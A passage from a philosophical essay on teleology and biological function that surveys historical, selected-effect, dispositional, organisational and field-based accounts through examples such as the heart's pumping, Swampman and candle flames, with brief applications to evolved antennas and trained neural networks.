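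Wright needed condition (b) for cases like the oxygen in our blood. Oxygen is there because it combines readily with haemoglobin, which satisfies (a). But combining with haemoglobin is how the oxygen gets there, not a result of its being there, so it fails (b) and Wright didn't count it as the oxygen's function. He thought the function was to release energy from food, which meets both conditions.

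Condition (a) avoids the old problem about time because X is a kind of thing, with earlier and later examples. The woman's heart can't have formed as a result of pumping it had yet to do, but it can have formed as a result of pumping that earlier hearts did. An ancestor's heart pumped blood, which kept the ancestor alive long enough to have children. The children inherited the genes for building hearts, and many generations later those genes built the woman's, so every cause came before its effect.

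This step also turns "what is it for?" into a question about history. The woman's heart pumps and thumps at every beat, but only the pumping helps explain why she has a heart. She would not have one if her ancestors' hearts had not pumped, but she would still have one if they had pumped silently. Nobody could discover this by looking only at her heart as it is now, because the events that led to it happened before it existed.

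Wright treated behaviour in much the same way, by adapting Charles Taylor's claim that purposive behaviour occurs because a goal requires it. In Wright's version, an animal does B for the sake of G if B tends to bring about G, and B occurs *because* it tends to bring about G. For example, a rat that has learned to press a lever for food presses it because pressing has brought food before, and it will keep pressing for a while after the experimenter disconnects the lever. *Operant Conditioning and a Paradox of Teleology* defends the view that some learned behaviour of this kind is goal-directed by Wright's definition. But the marble's earlier trips to the bottom of the bowl don't influence its next one. It rolls left because the surface slopes left, and it would do the same on its first trip.

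The definition fits human action less well. Past success can't explain why alchemists kept trying to make the philosopher's stone, and Wright's condition fails, as Taylor's did, if the woman doesn't know that the shop she sets out for has burned down. Intentions therefore seem to require the earlier account in terms of desires and beliefs, even if history helps explain what those desires and beliefs are about.

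*Two Kinds of Teleological Explanation* objects that analyses like Wright's save teleology only by turning it into a kind of efficient causation. That description is fair, but this change is the main appeal of such analyses for anyone who wants to define purpose without using purpose words.

### A leaking hose and a stick in a stream

In 1976 the American philosopher Christopher Boorse imagined a scientist who builds a laser and supplies it with chlorine gas through a rubber hose. The hose springs a leak. The scientist notices it, but he breathes in the gas and passes out before he can mend it. The leak is still there because it knocked him out, and knocking him out was a result of the leak. By Wright's definition, the leak's function is therefore to knock out the scientist.

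Godfrey-Smith (1993), in *Functions*, adapts the example so that it doesn't involve a person. A small rock in a fast stream props up a larger one, and would wash away if it didn't. So the small rock is there because it holds up the larger one, but hardly anyone would say this is what it is for.

In Bedau's example, a stick floating down a stream lodges against a rock and creates a backwash that pins it there. The stick keeps creating the backwash because it is pinned. On Wright's account of behaviour, the stick creates the backwash for the sake of staying against the rock.

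These cases would be hard to exclude by changing a word or two of the definition, because so many things have effects that keep them in existence. A deep rut in a dirt road, for example, guides cars into it, and their wheels keep it deep. But the rut, the leak and the stick each persist as a single thing, whereas the woman's heart is a new one that resembles her ancestors' hearts because of inheritance. This difference suggests a way to repair Wright's definition.

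### Restricting the history to selection

The American philosopher Ruth Millikan's *In Defense of Proper Functions* summarises a theory she set out at length in 1984, in which functions depend on a history of copying. Roughly, one thing is a copy of another if it has certain features because the other had them, so that a different original would have led to a correspondingly different copy. Genes are copies in this sense, and some of them normally build hearts. A heart's function is whatever earlier hearts did that helps explain why those genes are still around.

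Karen Neander, an Australian philosopher, put the restriction in terms of evolution. For her, a part's function is whatever parts of that type did that helped an organism's ancestors survive and reproduce, and so led natural selection to favour the genes behind the part. Amundson and Lauder (1994), in *Function Without Purpose*, call this the "selected effect" account. The leak, the stick and the small rock are not copies of earlier ones, so they have no function on either version.

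The account also matches much of what biologists do. The philosopher Justin Garson points out that when biologists say a zebra's stripes function to deter biting flies, they often mean to explain why zebras have stripes at all. Darwin's notebooks already contain a similar idea. According to Lennox's *Darwin Was a Teleologist*, Darwin called the answer to "What is it for?" a "final cause", and said a feature had none if he thought it wasn't for anything.

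Philosophers disagree about how much selection the account needs. Buller (1998), in *Etiological Theories of Function*, distinguishes a strong version, which requires selection to have favoured the trait over alternatives, from a weak version, which requires only that the trait helped ancestors to reproduce and so contributed to its own recurrence. If every animal in some lineage had always had an equally good heart, those hearts would have a function only on the weak version. In practice, hearts usually have a function on both versions, because every generation includes some defective hearts.

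### From 1 per cent to 99 per cent

A small calculation shows how past effects can explain why a trait is common. Suppose that 1 per cent of a large asexual population has some trait, that offspring always inherit it, and that its bearers leave 5 per cent more offspring on average than the others. If p is the fraction with the trait and p′ is the fraction one generation later, then

p′/(1 − p′) = 1.05 × p/(1 − p).

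The ratio of bearers to non-bearers starts at 1 to 99. For it to reach 99 to 1, it must grow by a factor of 99², or 9,801. The number of generations this takes is

n = ln 9801 / ln 1.05 ≈ 188.

Bacteria that divide every half hour would reach that point in about four days. Without the advantage, and ignoring chance, the trait would still be at 1 per cent. So almost every member of the population now has the trait because of what it did for its earlier bearers, generation after generation.

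The equation doesn't include which effect produced the 5 per cent advantage. It might be digesting milk, escaping predators or anything else that affects reproduction. A biologist has to find that out to identify the function.

### The heart's sound, and a heart that fails

Every heart that pumped also thumped, so selection made both effects equally common. The American philosopher Elliott Sober used a child's toy to show how selection can still depend on only one of them. The toy contains balls of several sizes and has shelves whose holes get smaller towards the bottom. The smallest balls are all green. Shaking the toy leaves only green balls at the bottom, but they are there because they are small, and their colour made no difference.

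By the same reasoning, pumping is the heart's selected effect and the sound is a by-product. Genes for a silent heart that pumped would have spread just as well as genes for a noisy one, but genes for a noisy heart that moved no blood would have died with the first animals to inherit them.

The account also allows for failure. During ventricular fibrillation, the heart quivers and pumps hardly any blood. But its function is still to pump, because that depends on what earlier hearts did, not on what this one is doing. Unlike any of the feedback theories, the account therefore provides a standard that a heart can fail to meet and that doesn't depend on anyone's plans.

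Nanay's *A Modal Theory of Function* accepts that a heart that skips a beat still has the function of pumping, but argues that the historical explanation of function is circular. To say that earlier hearts pumped, we must first know which things are hearts. If something is a heart because it is for pumping, we have already assumed the function we are trying to explain.

The best reply is that biologists can identify hearts by descent. They recognise a bat's wing and a human arm as versions of the same limb, even though only the wing is for flying, because both animals inherited the limb from a common ancestor. They can likewise recognise a fibrillating heart as a heart because it develops from inherited genes, in the same place and way as other hearts. Some cases will be borderline, such as a lump of muscle so malformed that nobody is sure what to call it, but these don't make the definition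 circular.

### What a thought is about

Millikan and Neander hoped that history could also explain how a state of the brain can be *about* something. A honeybee that has found nectar performs a dance whose angle corresponds to the direction of the nectar, and other bees fly off in that direction. Bees went on dancing and following dances over the generations because the followers found nectar when the dance matched the nectar's location. In Millikan's view, that history is why the dance means that there is nectar in a certain direction, and why the dance is wrong if there isn't any there.

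This works less well for a frog that snaps at a passing pellet. Millikan thinks the frog's brain state represents food, because snapping helped earlier frogs only when they caught something they could eat. On her view, the frog has made a mistake. Neander thinks the state represents something small, dark and moving, because that is what the frog's visual system responds to. The pellet fits that description, so on her view the frog has represented it correctly. Millikan and Neander disagree even though they accept the same account of what happened to the frog's ancestors, so history seems to narrow down the content of a brain state without settling it.

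The woman's thought of the shop raises a further problem, because her ancestors had no such thought for selection to favour. Millikan argues that new things can derive functions from whatever produces them. A chameleon on a patterned carpet may turn a colour that no chameleon has turned before. That colour has the function of matching the carpet, because earlier chameleons survived when their skin matched whatever they were sitting on. Under abnormal conditions, the mechanism that changes the chameleon's colour may produce one that can't do what it is supposed to do. Similarly, a new desire could derive its function from an inherited capacity to form desires and act on them.

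### Tools, evolved antennas and trained networks

As Nahas puts it, an artefact like a knife gets its purpose from outside, from whoever made it or uses it. Wright's definition covers many such cases. Tugby gives the example of chairs, which manufacturers keep making because people find them comfortable to sit on. But the first can opener was for opening cans before it had opened any. Its inventor made it because she expected it to open them, so the explanation involves somebody's thoughts.

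On Millikan's account of derived functions, the inventor's intention has the function of bringing about what she intends, and the can opener derives its function from that intention. This explains the maker's purpose, which the simplest accounts of artefacts leave unexplained, but it relies on a historical theory of intentions that may be wrong. The account also explains why the thermostat with the bent strip is faulty, since its maker built it to hold the temperature on the dial.

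Some machines have parts that nobody gave a specific purpose. In 2006 NASA launched three small satellites, each carrying an antenna that looked like a mangled paper clip. Gregory Hornby, Jason Lohn and their colleagues had written a program that generated random wire shapes, calculated how well each would perform, and copied the better ones with small random changes. The engineers knew what the antenna was for but had no purpose in mind for any particular bend. If a bend has a function, it is because wires with that bend performed better and the program copied them.

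The engineers chose what counted as "better", but that doesn't mean the bends only borrow their functions from them. Farmers choose which sheepdogs to breed from, and we can still say what a sheepdog's crouch is for by looking at which dogs they kept and why.

The training of neural networks is harder to classify. A network contains a large number of adjustable values called weights, and training typically changes each weight w by a rule such as

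w′ = w − η ∂L/∂w.

Here L measures the network's errors on some examples, η sets the size of the step, and w′ is the new weight. The weight moves in whichever direction would reduce the errors. A trained network's weights therefore have their values largely because of how such changes affected earlier errors, which is close to what Wright required. But there are no rival networks and no copying, so the stricter accounts of Millikan and Neander don't obviously apply. Some defenders of selected effects also count processes that retain some things and discard others, as a growing brain does with the connections between its cells. Their view makes it easier to include training, but the rut in the road may then count too.

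If training does confer functions, they may differ from the ones the designers intended. In 2016 Marco Tulio Ribeiro and colleagues deliberately trained an image classifier on photographs in which the wolves had snow behind them and the huskies did not. It learned to label a husky in snow as a wolf. This is a failure at telling wolves from huskies, but judged by the history of its training, the classifier's sensitivity to snow is doing what it did when it reduced errors.

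The philosopher Patrick Butlin argues in *Machine Learning, Functions and Goals* (2022) that reinforcement learning produces agents and supervised learning does not. In supervised learning, a system gets better at giving the right output for each input separately. In reinforcement learning, its outputs affect which inputs it receives next, and training favours outputs that lead to good results over a series of steps. Butlin's distinction seems sensible, since in reinforcement learning a move in a game can persist because of what it leads to, as the rat's lever presses do.

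Dimitri Coelho Mollo and Raphaël Millière apply the historical theory to content in *The Vector Grounding Problem* (2023). Language models learn mainly by predicting the next word in a text, so their inner states might have only the function of tracking words. Coelho Mollo and Millière argue that some models can nevertheless represent things in the world, especially models trained further on people's ratings of their answers. If people prefer true answers, training favours states that correspond to the facts. But people can also prefer answers that merely sound true, and then the history would support a different function. Someone would have to find out whether being true or sounding true produced the better ratings, just as with the heart's pumping and its sound.

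### Harvey without Darwin

William Harvey knew what hearts do and what they are for more than two centuries before Darwin published his theory. So it can seem absurd to say that "the heart's function is to pump blood" is a claim about natural selection.

Millikan replies that her theory is meant to be a discovery about functions, like the discovery that water is H₂O, and not an account of what people mean by "function". People could recognise water long before chemists made that discovery. Neander, by contrast, thinks modern biologists do have selected effects in mind when they talk about functions. She thinks Harvey could have had a different concept, just as physicists before Einstein had a different concept of mass.

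Either reply explains how Harvey could be right about the heart. He calculated that it pumps out more blood in half an hour than the whole body contains, so the blood must circulate. An activity this important to living animals was probably important to their ancestors too, so Harvey had good evidence for the historical claim without considering it.

The comparison with water creates a problem, however. If it turned out that a god had made hearts last Thursday and planted misleading fossils, Millikan's theory would imply that hearts had no selected function. Most people would more naturally conclude that hearts were for pumping because the god had made them for that. Wright's looser definition allows this, since hearts would still be there because they pump. It also explains how Harvey and Darwin could agree about what the heart is for while disagreeing about how it came to exist.

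### Swampman

In 1987 Davidson imagined that lightning strikes a dead tree in a swamp while he is standing nearby. The lightning destroys his body and, by coincidence, turns the tree into an exact physical replica of him. The replica walks out of the swamp, greets his friends in English, goes to his house and appears to write philosophy. Davidson thought that it couldn't really recognise his friends, because it had never met them, and that its words had no meaning.

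On the historical account, Swampman's heart has no function either. It pumps blood exactly as Davidson's did, and Swampman will die if it stops, but no earlier heart helps explain why it is there.

In *Function, Fitness and Disposition*, Mitchell defends the historical account against examples of physical "doubles" like this one. She argues that rival accounts based on what a trait is disposed to do now don't address the problem the historical account was meant to solve. Davidson has a heart partly because hearts pumped blood for his ancestors, whereas Swampman has one because of a freak bolt of lightning. If functions are supposed to explain why things are there, it is reasonable to say that only Davidson's heart has a function.

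But a doctor who found Swampman clutching his chest would surely say that something had gone wrong with his heart. A defender of the historical account can answer that the doctor is thinking of him as a human being, whose heart would have a function. That may explain why she talks this way, but her treatment doesn't seem to depend on that mistake. She could know that lightning created him and still want to get his heart pumping, because it keeps him alive. This suggests that doctors need an idea of function that doesn't depend on the distant past, even if evolutionary biologists don't need one.

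The example is more damaging to historical accounts of thought. Suppose that lightning also makes a duplicate of the woman as she leaves for the shop. The duplicate turns left at the roadworks, finds the milk and is annoyed to discover she has no money. Millikan's theory implies that she never wanted milk and had no beliefs about where to find it. Millikan accepted this conclusion about accidental doubles, arguing that a theory of real creatures need not suit every creature we can imagine. A theory of water doesn't have to match our intuitions about imaginary liquids. But the duplicate would change her route if the shop moved, and stop looking once she had the milk. It is hard to see what having ancestors would add to the explanation of her walk.

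### First uses and lost uses

A useful trait must appear before selection can favour it. The first adult who kept making lactase could digest milk better than her neighbours, but on the historical account, digesting milk was not yet a function of making the enzyme in adulthood. Her descendants could make the same enzyme and get the same benefit, and in them it would have that function once selection had favoured the trait.

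Defenders of the account accept this, and I think they are right to, because the first occurrence was an accident. Even if each copy of a new gene leaves an average of 1.05 copies in the next generation, the gene has about a 91 per cent chance of eventually disappearing, assuming the number varies at random as in the simplest models. When the gene does spread, there is no exact moment at which it acquires its function. On Buller's weak version this could happen in the second generation, but on the strong version it happens only once selection has favoured the gene over its rivals. The vague boundary isn't a serious problem for either version, since there is also no exact moment at which the gene becomes common.

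Traits that have lost their use raise the opposite problem. Cave fish descend from fish that could see, and some still have eyes, although they live in total darkness. If any past selection is enough to give a trait a function, those eyes are still for seeing. The usual solution is to count only recent selection. Seeing has not helped to preserve the eyes for many generations, so it is no longer their function. *Two arguments for the etiological theory over the modal theory of biological function* (Leahy and Huber, 2017) develops a theory of how functions disappear as part of its defence of the historical account.

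Counting recent selection also helps with traits that have acquired new uses. Female turtles dig nests with their flippers, which helps to maintain flippers in the population. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy therefore counts digging as one of the flippers' functions on the historical account, but denies that flippers are *designed* for it. Feathers may have begun as an aid to catching insects, but they have long persisted in birds partly because they enable flight.

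It can be hard to tell whether a trait has lost its use. Tugby mentions the whale's pelvis as a possible example, since whales have no hind legs. But in 2014 James Dines and colleagues found evidence that sexual selection has shaped these bones, which anchor muscles that control the penis. So the pelvis may well have a function other than walking, which nobody could have established from its original use alone.

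### Does selection presuppose purpose?

A more fundamental objection is that natural selection can't explain purpose because it depends on organisms that are already purposeful. Talbott (2020), in *Natural Selection and the Purposes of Life*, points out that selection requires variation, inheritance and a struggle to survive. He argues that organisms produce all three through activities that are already directed at ends, such as repairing and copying their DNA, building new cells and working to stay alive. He quotes the philosopher Georg Toepfer, who concludes that evolutionary theory "cannot provide the foundation for teleology" because it presupposes organisms that function.

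Talbott is right that most organisms we know of do these things, but selection doesn't require them to. Ayala (1970), in *Teleological Explanations in Evolutionary Biology*, describes natural selection as differential reproduction and as a mechanistic process. The calculation above used only a starting fraction, perfect inheritance and a 5 per cent difference in the number of offspring. It would give the same answer whether or not any of the organisms were striving for anything.

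Sol Spiegelman and his colleagues demonstrated this with molecules in 1967. They mixed RNA from a virus with raw materials and the enzyme that copies it, then repeatedly moved a little of the mixture to a fresh tube. Shorter molecules took less time to copy, and after 74 transfers the RNA had lost 83 per cent of its original length. The experiment depended on living things, since the enzyme came from infected bacteria and the researchers did the transferring. But the difference in copying speed is enough to explain why short molecules took over, without supposing that they wanted to be short.

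The same reasoning applies to the complicated organisms that Talbott has in mind. A bacterium's system for repairing DNA has a function because earlier versions helped earlier bacteria to reproduce. Those bacteria had other parts with functions, which had histories of their own. The explanation isn't circular, because it keeps going further back instead of returning to the parts it started with, and it ends with simpler things that copied themselves without having any functions. Nobody yet knows what those were, but this large gap in our knowledge of how life began doesn't mean that the definition assumes a purpose.

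Talbott also complains that selection explains only how useful traits survive, not how they arise. He notes that mutations often depend on a cell's repair systems, and that in bacteria these systems are necessary for nearly all the mutations that ultraviolet light causes. However, a repair system can help produce a mutation without aiming at a useful one. On the historical account, a new trait has no function when it first appears, so its arrival has no purpose to explain.

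This defence makes another of Bedau's counterexamples harder to answer. Clay crystals grow in layers, and a flaw in one layer can recur in the next. Pieces break off and seed new crystals with the same flaw. If a flaw makes crystals break up and spread faster, it can become common because of that effect, even on a planet that has never had life. Unlike the stick and the leaking hose, these crystals copy themselves, pass on their flaws and reproduce at different rates, which is all that selection needs.

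A defender of the historical account could accept that the flaw has the function of breaking up crystals. This is less strange than it sounds if life began with something not much more complicated than clay. Someone who finds it absurd could require that the crystals be alive, but would then have to define life without mentioning functions. Or they could require, as Bedau would, that spreading be good for the crystals, but would then have to explain why spreading is good for a plant and not for a piece of clay.

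## Definitions that leave out the distant past, from 1975

Since 1975, several philosophers and biologists have tried to define functions or goals in a way that would suit Swampman's doctor, based on what a system is like now or over a fairly short time.

### A part's role in the whole

In *Functional Analysis* (1975), the American philosopher Robert Cummins argued that a part's function explains how the whole manages to do something. He thought his colleagues were wrong to assume that it explains why the part is there. A worker on an assembly line does many things in a day, but her function on the line is whatever we have to mention to explain how the line makes its product.

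Put more exactly, the function of x in a system s is to do F, relative to some analysis of how s is able to do G, if

- x is capable of doing F in s, and
- the analysis appropriately and adequately explains how s can do G, partly by mentioning that x can do F.

The circulatory system can carry food and oxygen round the body, and any good explanation of how it does this includes the heart's ability to pump. So pumping is the heart's function, both in Swampman and in everyone else.

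Cummins dropped the question of why a part is there because he thought that what the part does doesn't explain its presence. Some single-celled animals have a contractile vacuole, a pouch that expels the water that seeps into them, and without it they would burst in fresh water. Related species in the sea also have one, although they have no excess water to expel. Cummins concluded that an animal has a vacuole because its genes specify one, whatever the vacuole does. He is right that selection doesn't change an individual animal's genes, but it can make the genes for a useful part common.

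The heart's sound is a harder case for Cummins. Each part of the circulatory system makes a noise, and the noises combine into a characteristic throb whose tempo the heart sets. This correctly explains how the system makes its noise, so it seems to give the heart the function of thumping. Cummins replied that an analysis is more appropriate the simpler the parts' abilities are compared with the whole's, the more they differ from it in kind, and the more complicated the organisation that connects them. Explaining a noise by smaller noises does poorly on all three criteria. He admitted that this leaves no sharp line between functions and other effects, which he called "philosophically disappointing".

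These tests give the right answer about the sound, but not about cancer. Tugby observes that cancer-causing genes are disposed to damage the body, though nobody thinks this is their function. A tumour spreads because some of its cells divide without stopping, dissolve the tissue around them, attract blood vessels and travel in the blood. Each of these abilities is simpler than the ability to kill a person and quite unlike it, and they are intricately organised. So an analysis of how tumours kill passes Cummins's tests very well.

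Cummins could answer that the genes have this function only relative to that analysis. This is true, but we still have to decide which abilities of the whole matter. Cummins saw that we can't just choose the abilities a system has when it is in "proper working order". The definition would be circular, because a thing is in working order if it can perform its functions.

His definition also has trouble with failure, because it requires x to be *capable* of doing F. A heart in ventricular fibrillation can't pump, so by this definition pumping isn't its function until its rhythm is restored. *Dispositionalism and Dysfunction* disputes the usual argument that accounts like Cummins's have no place for dysfunction. One could, for instance, analyse a typical human circulation and use it to explain what has gone wrong in a patient whose heart is fibrillating. But that requires a reason to treat the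 typical circulation as the standard for the patient's, and Cummins's definition doesn't supply one.

### A propensity to survive

In *Functions* (1987), the philosophers John Bigelow and Robert Pargetter proposed that a part has a biological function if and only if it gives a creature a propensity that improves the creature's chances of surviving in its natural habitat. They compared this with fragility. Just as a glass can be fragile without ever breaking, a bee's sting has a function even though most bees never use it.

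They left the exact formula open, but in a simple version an effect E is a function if

P(survival | E) > P(survival | no E),

where both probabilities refer to the natural habitat. Pumping passes easily. It would also pass if the whole world had come into existence by chance five minutes ago. Bigelow and Pargetter thought it absurd that hearts in such a world should have no function, as the selected-effect account implies. On their own account a useful new trait has its function from the start, and can spread because of it. Theirs is one of the accounts that Mitchell accused of missing the point of the historical ones.

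Where doctors have stethoscopes, the sound of the heart also improves people's chances of survival. Bigelow and Pargetter conceded that it "sounds wrong" to call alerting doctors a function of the heartbeat. They suggested excluding it as an automatic by-product, which would be there whether or not doctors listened. This seems right, but it means asking whether the sound's usefulness helps explain why the sound is there, which is Wright's question. A definition that includes that question is no longer purely forward-looking.

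Small benefits are another difficulty. A beard might catch on a branch and stop a man from falling off a cliff, so beards very slightly improve a man's chance of survival. The philosopher Peter McLaughlin objected in 2001 that almost any effect would help in some possible situation. Requiring a minimum benefit would exclude the beard, but also some real functions that matter only in rare emergencies.

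Bigelow and Pargetter explain well why healthy organs keep their functions when another organ fails. When someone's heart stops, his kidneys soon do him no good, but they would if the heart were working. Bigelow and Pargetter therefore extend "natural habitat" to an organ's surroundings inside the body, which must be a "functioning, healthy" system of the kind usual for the species. This doesn't help the heart itself, since a quivering heart would be useless even in healthy surroundings. And we can't tell whether the surroundings are functioning until we know what the other organs are for. Dropping "functioning, healthy" and keeping only "usual for the species" avoids this circularity, but it makes any defect normal once it is common enough.

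### A circle of causes

The German philosopher Immanuel Kant described living things in a way that looks circular. In the *Critique of the Power of Judgment* (1790), as Nahas explains, he compared organisms with artefacts, since both have an intricate order that matter seems unlikely to fall into by itself. But organisms also grow, repair themselves and reproduce, and each of their parts is both a means and an end for the others. One wheel in a watch moves another but doesn't make it. Kant's example of an organism was a tree, which produces the leaves that keep it alive, so stripping them off repeatedly will kill it.

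The tree involves a circle of causes, which is different from a circular definition. If we define leaves as the parts that are for feeding a tree, and feeding as what leaves are for, someone who doesn't already know what either is for can't use the definitions. The causes in the tree can be set out like this:

this year's leaves → sugar → next year's leaves → more sugar.

Each arrow runs forward in time, and next year's leaves are new ones, so nothing causes itself. A botanist could check every arrow without deciding what leaves are for. So a definition can refer to a circular process without being circular, if it describes the process without purpose words.

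Kant himself didn't think that science would ever explain organisms in this way. He denied that there could be a Newton who would explain a blade of grass by mechanical laws, and he treated purpose as a principle that guides our study of organisms. Mossio, Saborido and Moreno (2009), in *An Organizational Account of Biological Functions*, were more optimistic. According to their definition, a type of part T has a function in a system S if and only if

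- T contributes to maintaining the organisation of S,
- that organisation helps to produce and maintain T, by constraining the processes involved, and
- S is "differentiated", meaning that it produces distinct structures that contribute to its maintenance in different ways.

The heart meets all three conditions for having a function: its pumping keeps the body alive, the body produces and maintains it, and the body also produces other parts, such as lungs and kidneys. Oxygen meets the first and third conditions, but the body doesn't produce it. Mossio and colleagues therefore call oxygen useful but deny that it has a function, although Wright had said it has one.

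Surprisingly, they accept that the heart's sound may also have a function. In a society with doctors, the sound can help keep a patient alive, and the living patient maintains the heart. If a heart murmur led to a life-saving operation, the patient's heart is still beating because of the sound it made, though this reasoning applies only to some patients. They call this function secondary because people can live without stethoscopes. Pumping is a primary function because it belongs to the most basic way a human body keeps going.

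The account treats a quivering heart as dysfunctional. The body is differentiated and produced the heart, but the heart no longer helps maintain the body. To call this a failure, we have to compare the patient with a class of similar systems in which hearts do help. If shared ancestry determines the class, the definition again depends partly on the distant past. If present resemblance determines it, the account needs a standard for how closely a dying person must resemble a healthy one to belong to the same class.

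Mossio and colleagues think that the circle of causes also provides the standard. They argue that the system's processes "must" behave in certain ways, or the system would cease to exist. But this "must" only states a condition for the system's existence. A marble must stay in the bowl to remain a marble in a bowl, but it does nothing wrong by rolling out. The important difference is presumably that an organism's own activity keeps it in existence, but this is also true of a fire.

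### The candle flame

A candle flame maintains itself. Its heat melts and vaporises the wax, keeps the vapour hot enough to burn, and creates a draught that brings in oxygen and carries off waste gases. If self-maintenance were enough to give something a purpose, both candle flames and hurricanes would have one.

This is why Mossio and colleagues added their third condition. They argue that the many chemicals in a flame all combine to produce a single pattern, so we can't assign different contributions to different parts. To show how a system could come to meet this condition, they describe a set of molecules that only speed up the production of copies of themselves. These molecules have no functions, however complicated their chemistry. If some of them begin to produce a membrane that keeps raw materials inside, the membrane and the original molecules contribute in different ways, so both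 have functions.

That requirement isn't very strict, and a candle may meet it. In his lectures on the candle, published in 1861, the physicist Michael Faraday described how the rising draught cools the outside of the wax. The rim therefore melts more slowly than the middle, and a cup forms that holds the liquid fuel. The flame causes the draught, the draught shapes the cup, and the cup supplies the flame with fuel. The cup and the draught are in different places and do different jobs, and the candle keeps remaking both as it burns down.

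One could treat the cup as part of the flame's surroundings, but the obvious way to draw the system's boundary is to include whatever the system makes and depends on, and that would include the cup. Mossio and colleagues could also accept that the cup has a function, since they leave open whether non-living things might have functions. Saying that the cup is for holding wax is not absurd, though it would be stranger if the candle were a natural object that nobody had designed.

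Justin Garson has made a similar complaint about later versions of the account, which use the term "closure of constraints". A constraint channels a process, as a blood vessel channels blood, and closure means that the constraints depend on one another. Garson argues that too many simple, non-living systems meet this condition. Rider (2024), in *Closure of Constraints as a Theoretical Model*, answers that the theory is better understood as a very general model than as a definition. Models are deliberately incomplete, so we should judge this one by whether it leads to good experiments. This may well be the best use of the theory. But the 2009 version uses "if, and only if", as a definition does, and a model can be useful for studying living things without settling which systems have purposes.

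### Does the account avoid history?

A heart needs time to contribute to its own survival. Heart muscle begins to die after about half an hour without blood, so an hour after the lightning, Swampman's heart is alive partly because it has been pumping. By then its presence has the kind of explanation Wright wanted, based on the past hour instead of millions of years.

At the moment the lightning strikes, though, his body hasn't maintained anything. If the second condition requires that the body has already maintained the heart, his heart acquires its function only after the heart has helped maintain the body and the body has maintained the heart. If it is enough that the body *would* maintain the heart, his heart has a function from the start, but this function doesn't explain why the heart is there. The organisational account can explain the heart's presence or do without the past, but it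 can't do both. Since Mossio and colleagues want the explanation, their account is best understood as a historical one with a much shorter history. The accounts given by Cummins and by Bigelow and Pargetter do avoid the past, but they leave the heart's presence unexplained.

One advantage of the shorter history is that the eyes of cave fish lose their function as soon as they stop helping to keep the fish alive, rather than many generations later. However, it is too short to explain the functions of reproductive organs. An animal's sex organs don't keep it alive, and Cummins had noted that in some salmon their use ends in death. Mossio and colleagues suggested that such organs help to maintain a larger system that continues through the generations, but admitted that nobody had yet worked out a theory of these systems. Saborido, Mossio and Moreno (2011), in *Biological Organization and Cross-Generation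 Functions*, tried to include reproduction in the same account. But if the system includes parents and offspring, a salmon's sex organs are there because of what its parents' organs did, which brings the account much closer to explaining function by ancestry.

### Direction from a surrounding field

The American biologist Daniel McShea began with goal-directed behaviour, rather than with parts and their functions as the accounts so far do. In a 2012 paper on "upper-directed systems", he proposed that a goal-directed thing moves inside a larger structure that directs it in a general way, without determining exactly what it does. He and the philosopher Gunnar Babcock later described these structures as fields. A bacterium in a chemical gradient, for example, turns at random but swims for longer before turning when food is becoming more concentrated. The bacterium returns to its course after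 a mistake and can reach the food from many starting points. The gradient is there throughout, so the explanation doesn't need a cause in the future.

Similarly, nerve signals and hormones from the rest of the body direct the heart by speeding it up when the body needs more blood. But they also make it thump faster, so we can't tell from the field alone which effect is the function. One could add that a part's function is whatever contributes to the goals of the whole. Tugby defends a theory of this kind, and he welcomes the possibility that it would give functions to parts of some nonliving systems.

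The theory excludes the planet, which moves in the sun's gravitational field but doesn't return to its orbit after a nudge. The marble is again harder to exclude, because the bowl and gravity surround it and bring it back to the bottom from anywhere on the side. One might exclude it because the bowl and gravity determine its path exactly, while the gradient only influences the bacterium. That wouldn't exclude a microscopic speck in a tiny bowl of water, which moves at random as water molecules knock it about but still tends to drift towards the bottom. A defender could accept that the speck is goal-directed to a small degree. This may be reasonable, but then the theory doesn't separate having a goal from settling into equilibrium, which is the difference Bedau and others were looking for.

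A field also makes a poor standard for failure. Newly hatched sea turtles crawl towards the brightest part of the horizon, which on a dark beach is usually over the sea. Near a town they may crawl towards the street lights and die. They are following the light as well as ever, so the field can't be what makes this a mistake. A quivering heart, by contrast, no longer responds properly to the body's signals, but this shows only that the signals have stopped directing it, not that it ought to respond to them.

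### Goals that explain without causing

Another recent view denies that explaining behavior by its goal means giving a cause. The philosopher Denis Walsh and others have developed an "ecological" account of agency, in which an organism responds to its surroundings as opportunities for, or obstacles to, what it is pursuing. The goal explains the organism's behavior because the behavior depends on what the goal requires, much as Charles Taylor had claimed. Physiologists may discover how the woman's nerves made her turn left at the roadworks, but on the ecological view, that explanation and the one that cites her goal are different, and neither replaces the other. If goals explain without causing, as the conservation of energy does, her arrival at the shop doesn't have to cause the turn that came before it.

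But the marble is as much of a problem here as it was for Taylor, since where it rolls depends on where the bottom of the bowl is. Defenders of the ecological view can say that goals explain only what agents do, but then their answer depends on what an agent is. They treat agency as something biologists can observe, and Nahas (2025) grants that this risks leaving it unclear where such explanations apply. He thinks the organisational account has the opposite weakness, because it concentrates on how living things physically sustain themselves and explains less about why they do what they do.

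He proposes that an agent pursues a way of life. An animal's feeding, hiding and breeding fit together over its whole life cycle, and the marble has nothing like this. A part's function explains why it is involved in some goal-directed activity and how it contributes to the agent's goal. The heart is for pumping because pumping helps the animal do everything else it does. The standard for judging a quivering heart comes from the animal, which may still be struggling to escape or breathe. This also makes sense of thermostats, whose purposes come from the people who use them.

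As a definition, though, it relies on "pursues" and "goal-directed". Nahas would not regard this as an oversight, because he argues that we have to understand agency before functions. That may be the right order for someone who can already recognise an agent, but a sceptic could agree with the biologist about every turn the bacterium made as it swam towards its food and still doubt that it was pursuing anything.

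## Experiments on when people accept explanations by purpose

Most people are less sceptical than this and readily see purposes even in pieces of cardboard. Psychologists have studied what makes them do so since the 1940s. Philosophers often defend a definition by appealing to what people would say about marbles, hearts and noses. Experiments can check whether people do say it, though not whether a bacterium is really pursuing its food.

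### Triangles that fight

In *An Experimental Study of Apparent Behavior*, Heider and Simmel (1944) showed 34 women undergraduates a film of about two and a half minutes in which a large triangle, a small triangle and a disc move around a rectangle with a flap like a door. The students saw it twice and were asked to write down what happened. All but one described the movements as the actions of living things, usually people and in two cases birds. The exception used geometrical terms almost throughout, but called the large triangle "he" towards the end. Nineteen students told a connected story, commonly about two men fighting over a woman.

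Heider and Simmel told the 36 students in a second group to treat the shapes as people. When asked why the disc went into the house, 33 said it was afraid of the fight or wanted to get away from it, and 35 described the large triangle in words such as "aggressive" or "bad-tempered". But asking why two triangles fought already assumes that they had reasons, so the first group is better evidence of what people see without prompting.

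A third group, of 44 students, saw the film backwards. All but two still described human actions, although their stories varied more, and one was about a prisoner escaping from his executioner. The students also had to say what kind of person each shape was, which must have encouraged such descriptions. Still, Heider and Simmel had arranged the shapes to chase and fight in the forward version, so they hadn't planned the story of the escaping prisoner.

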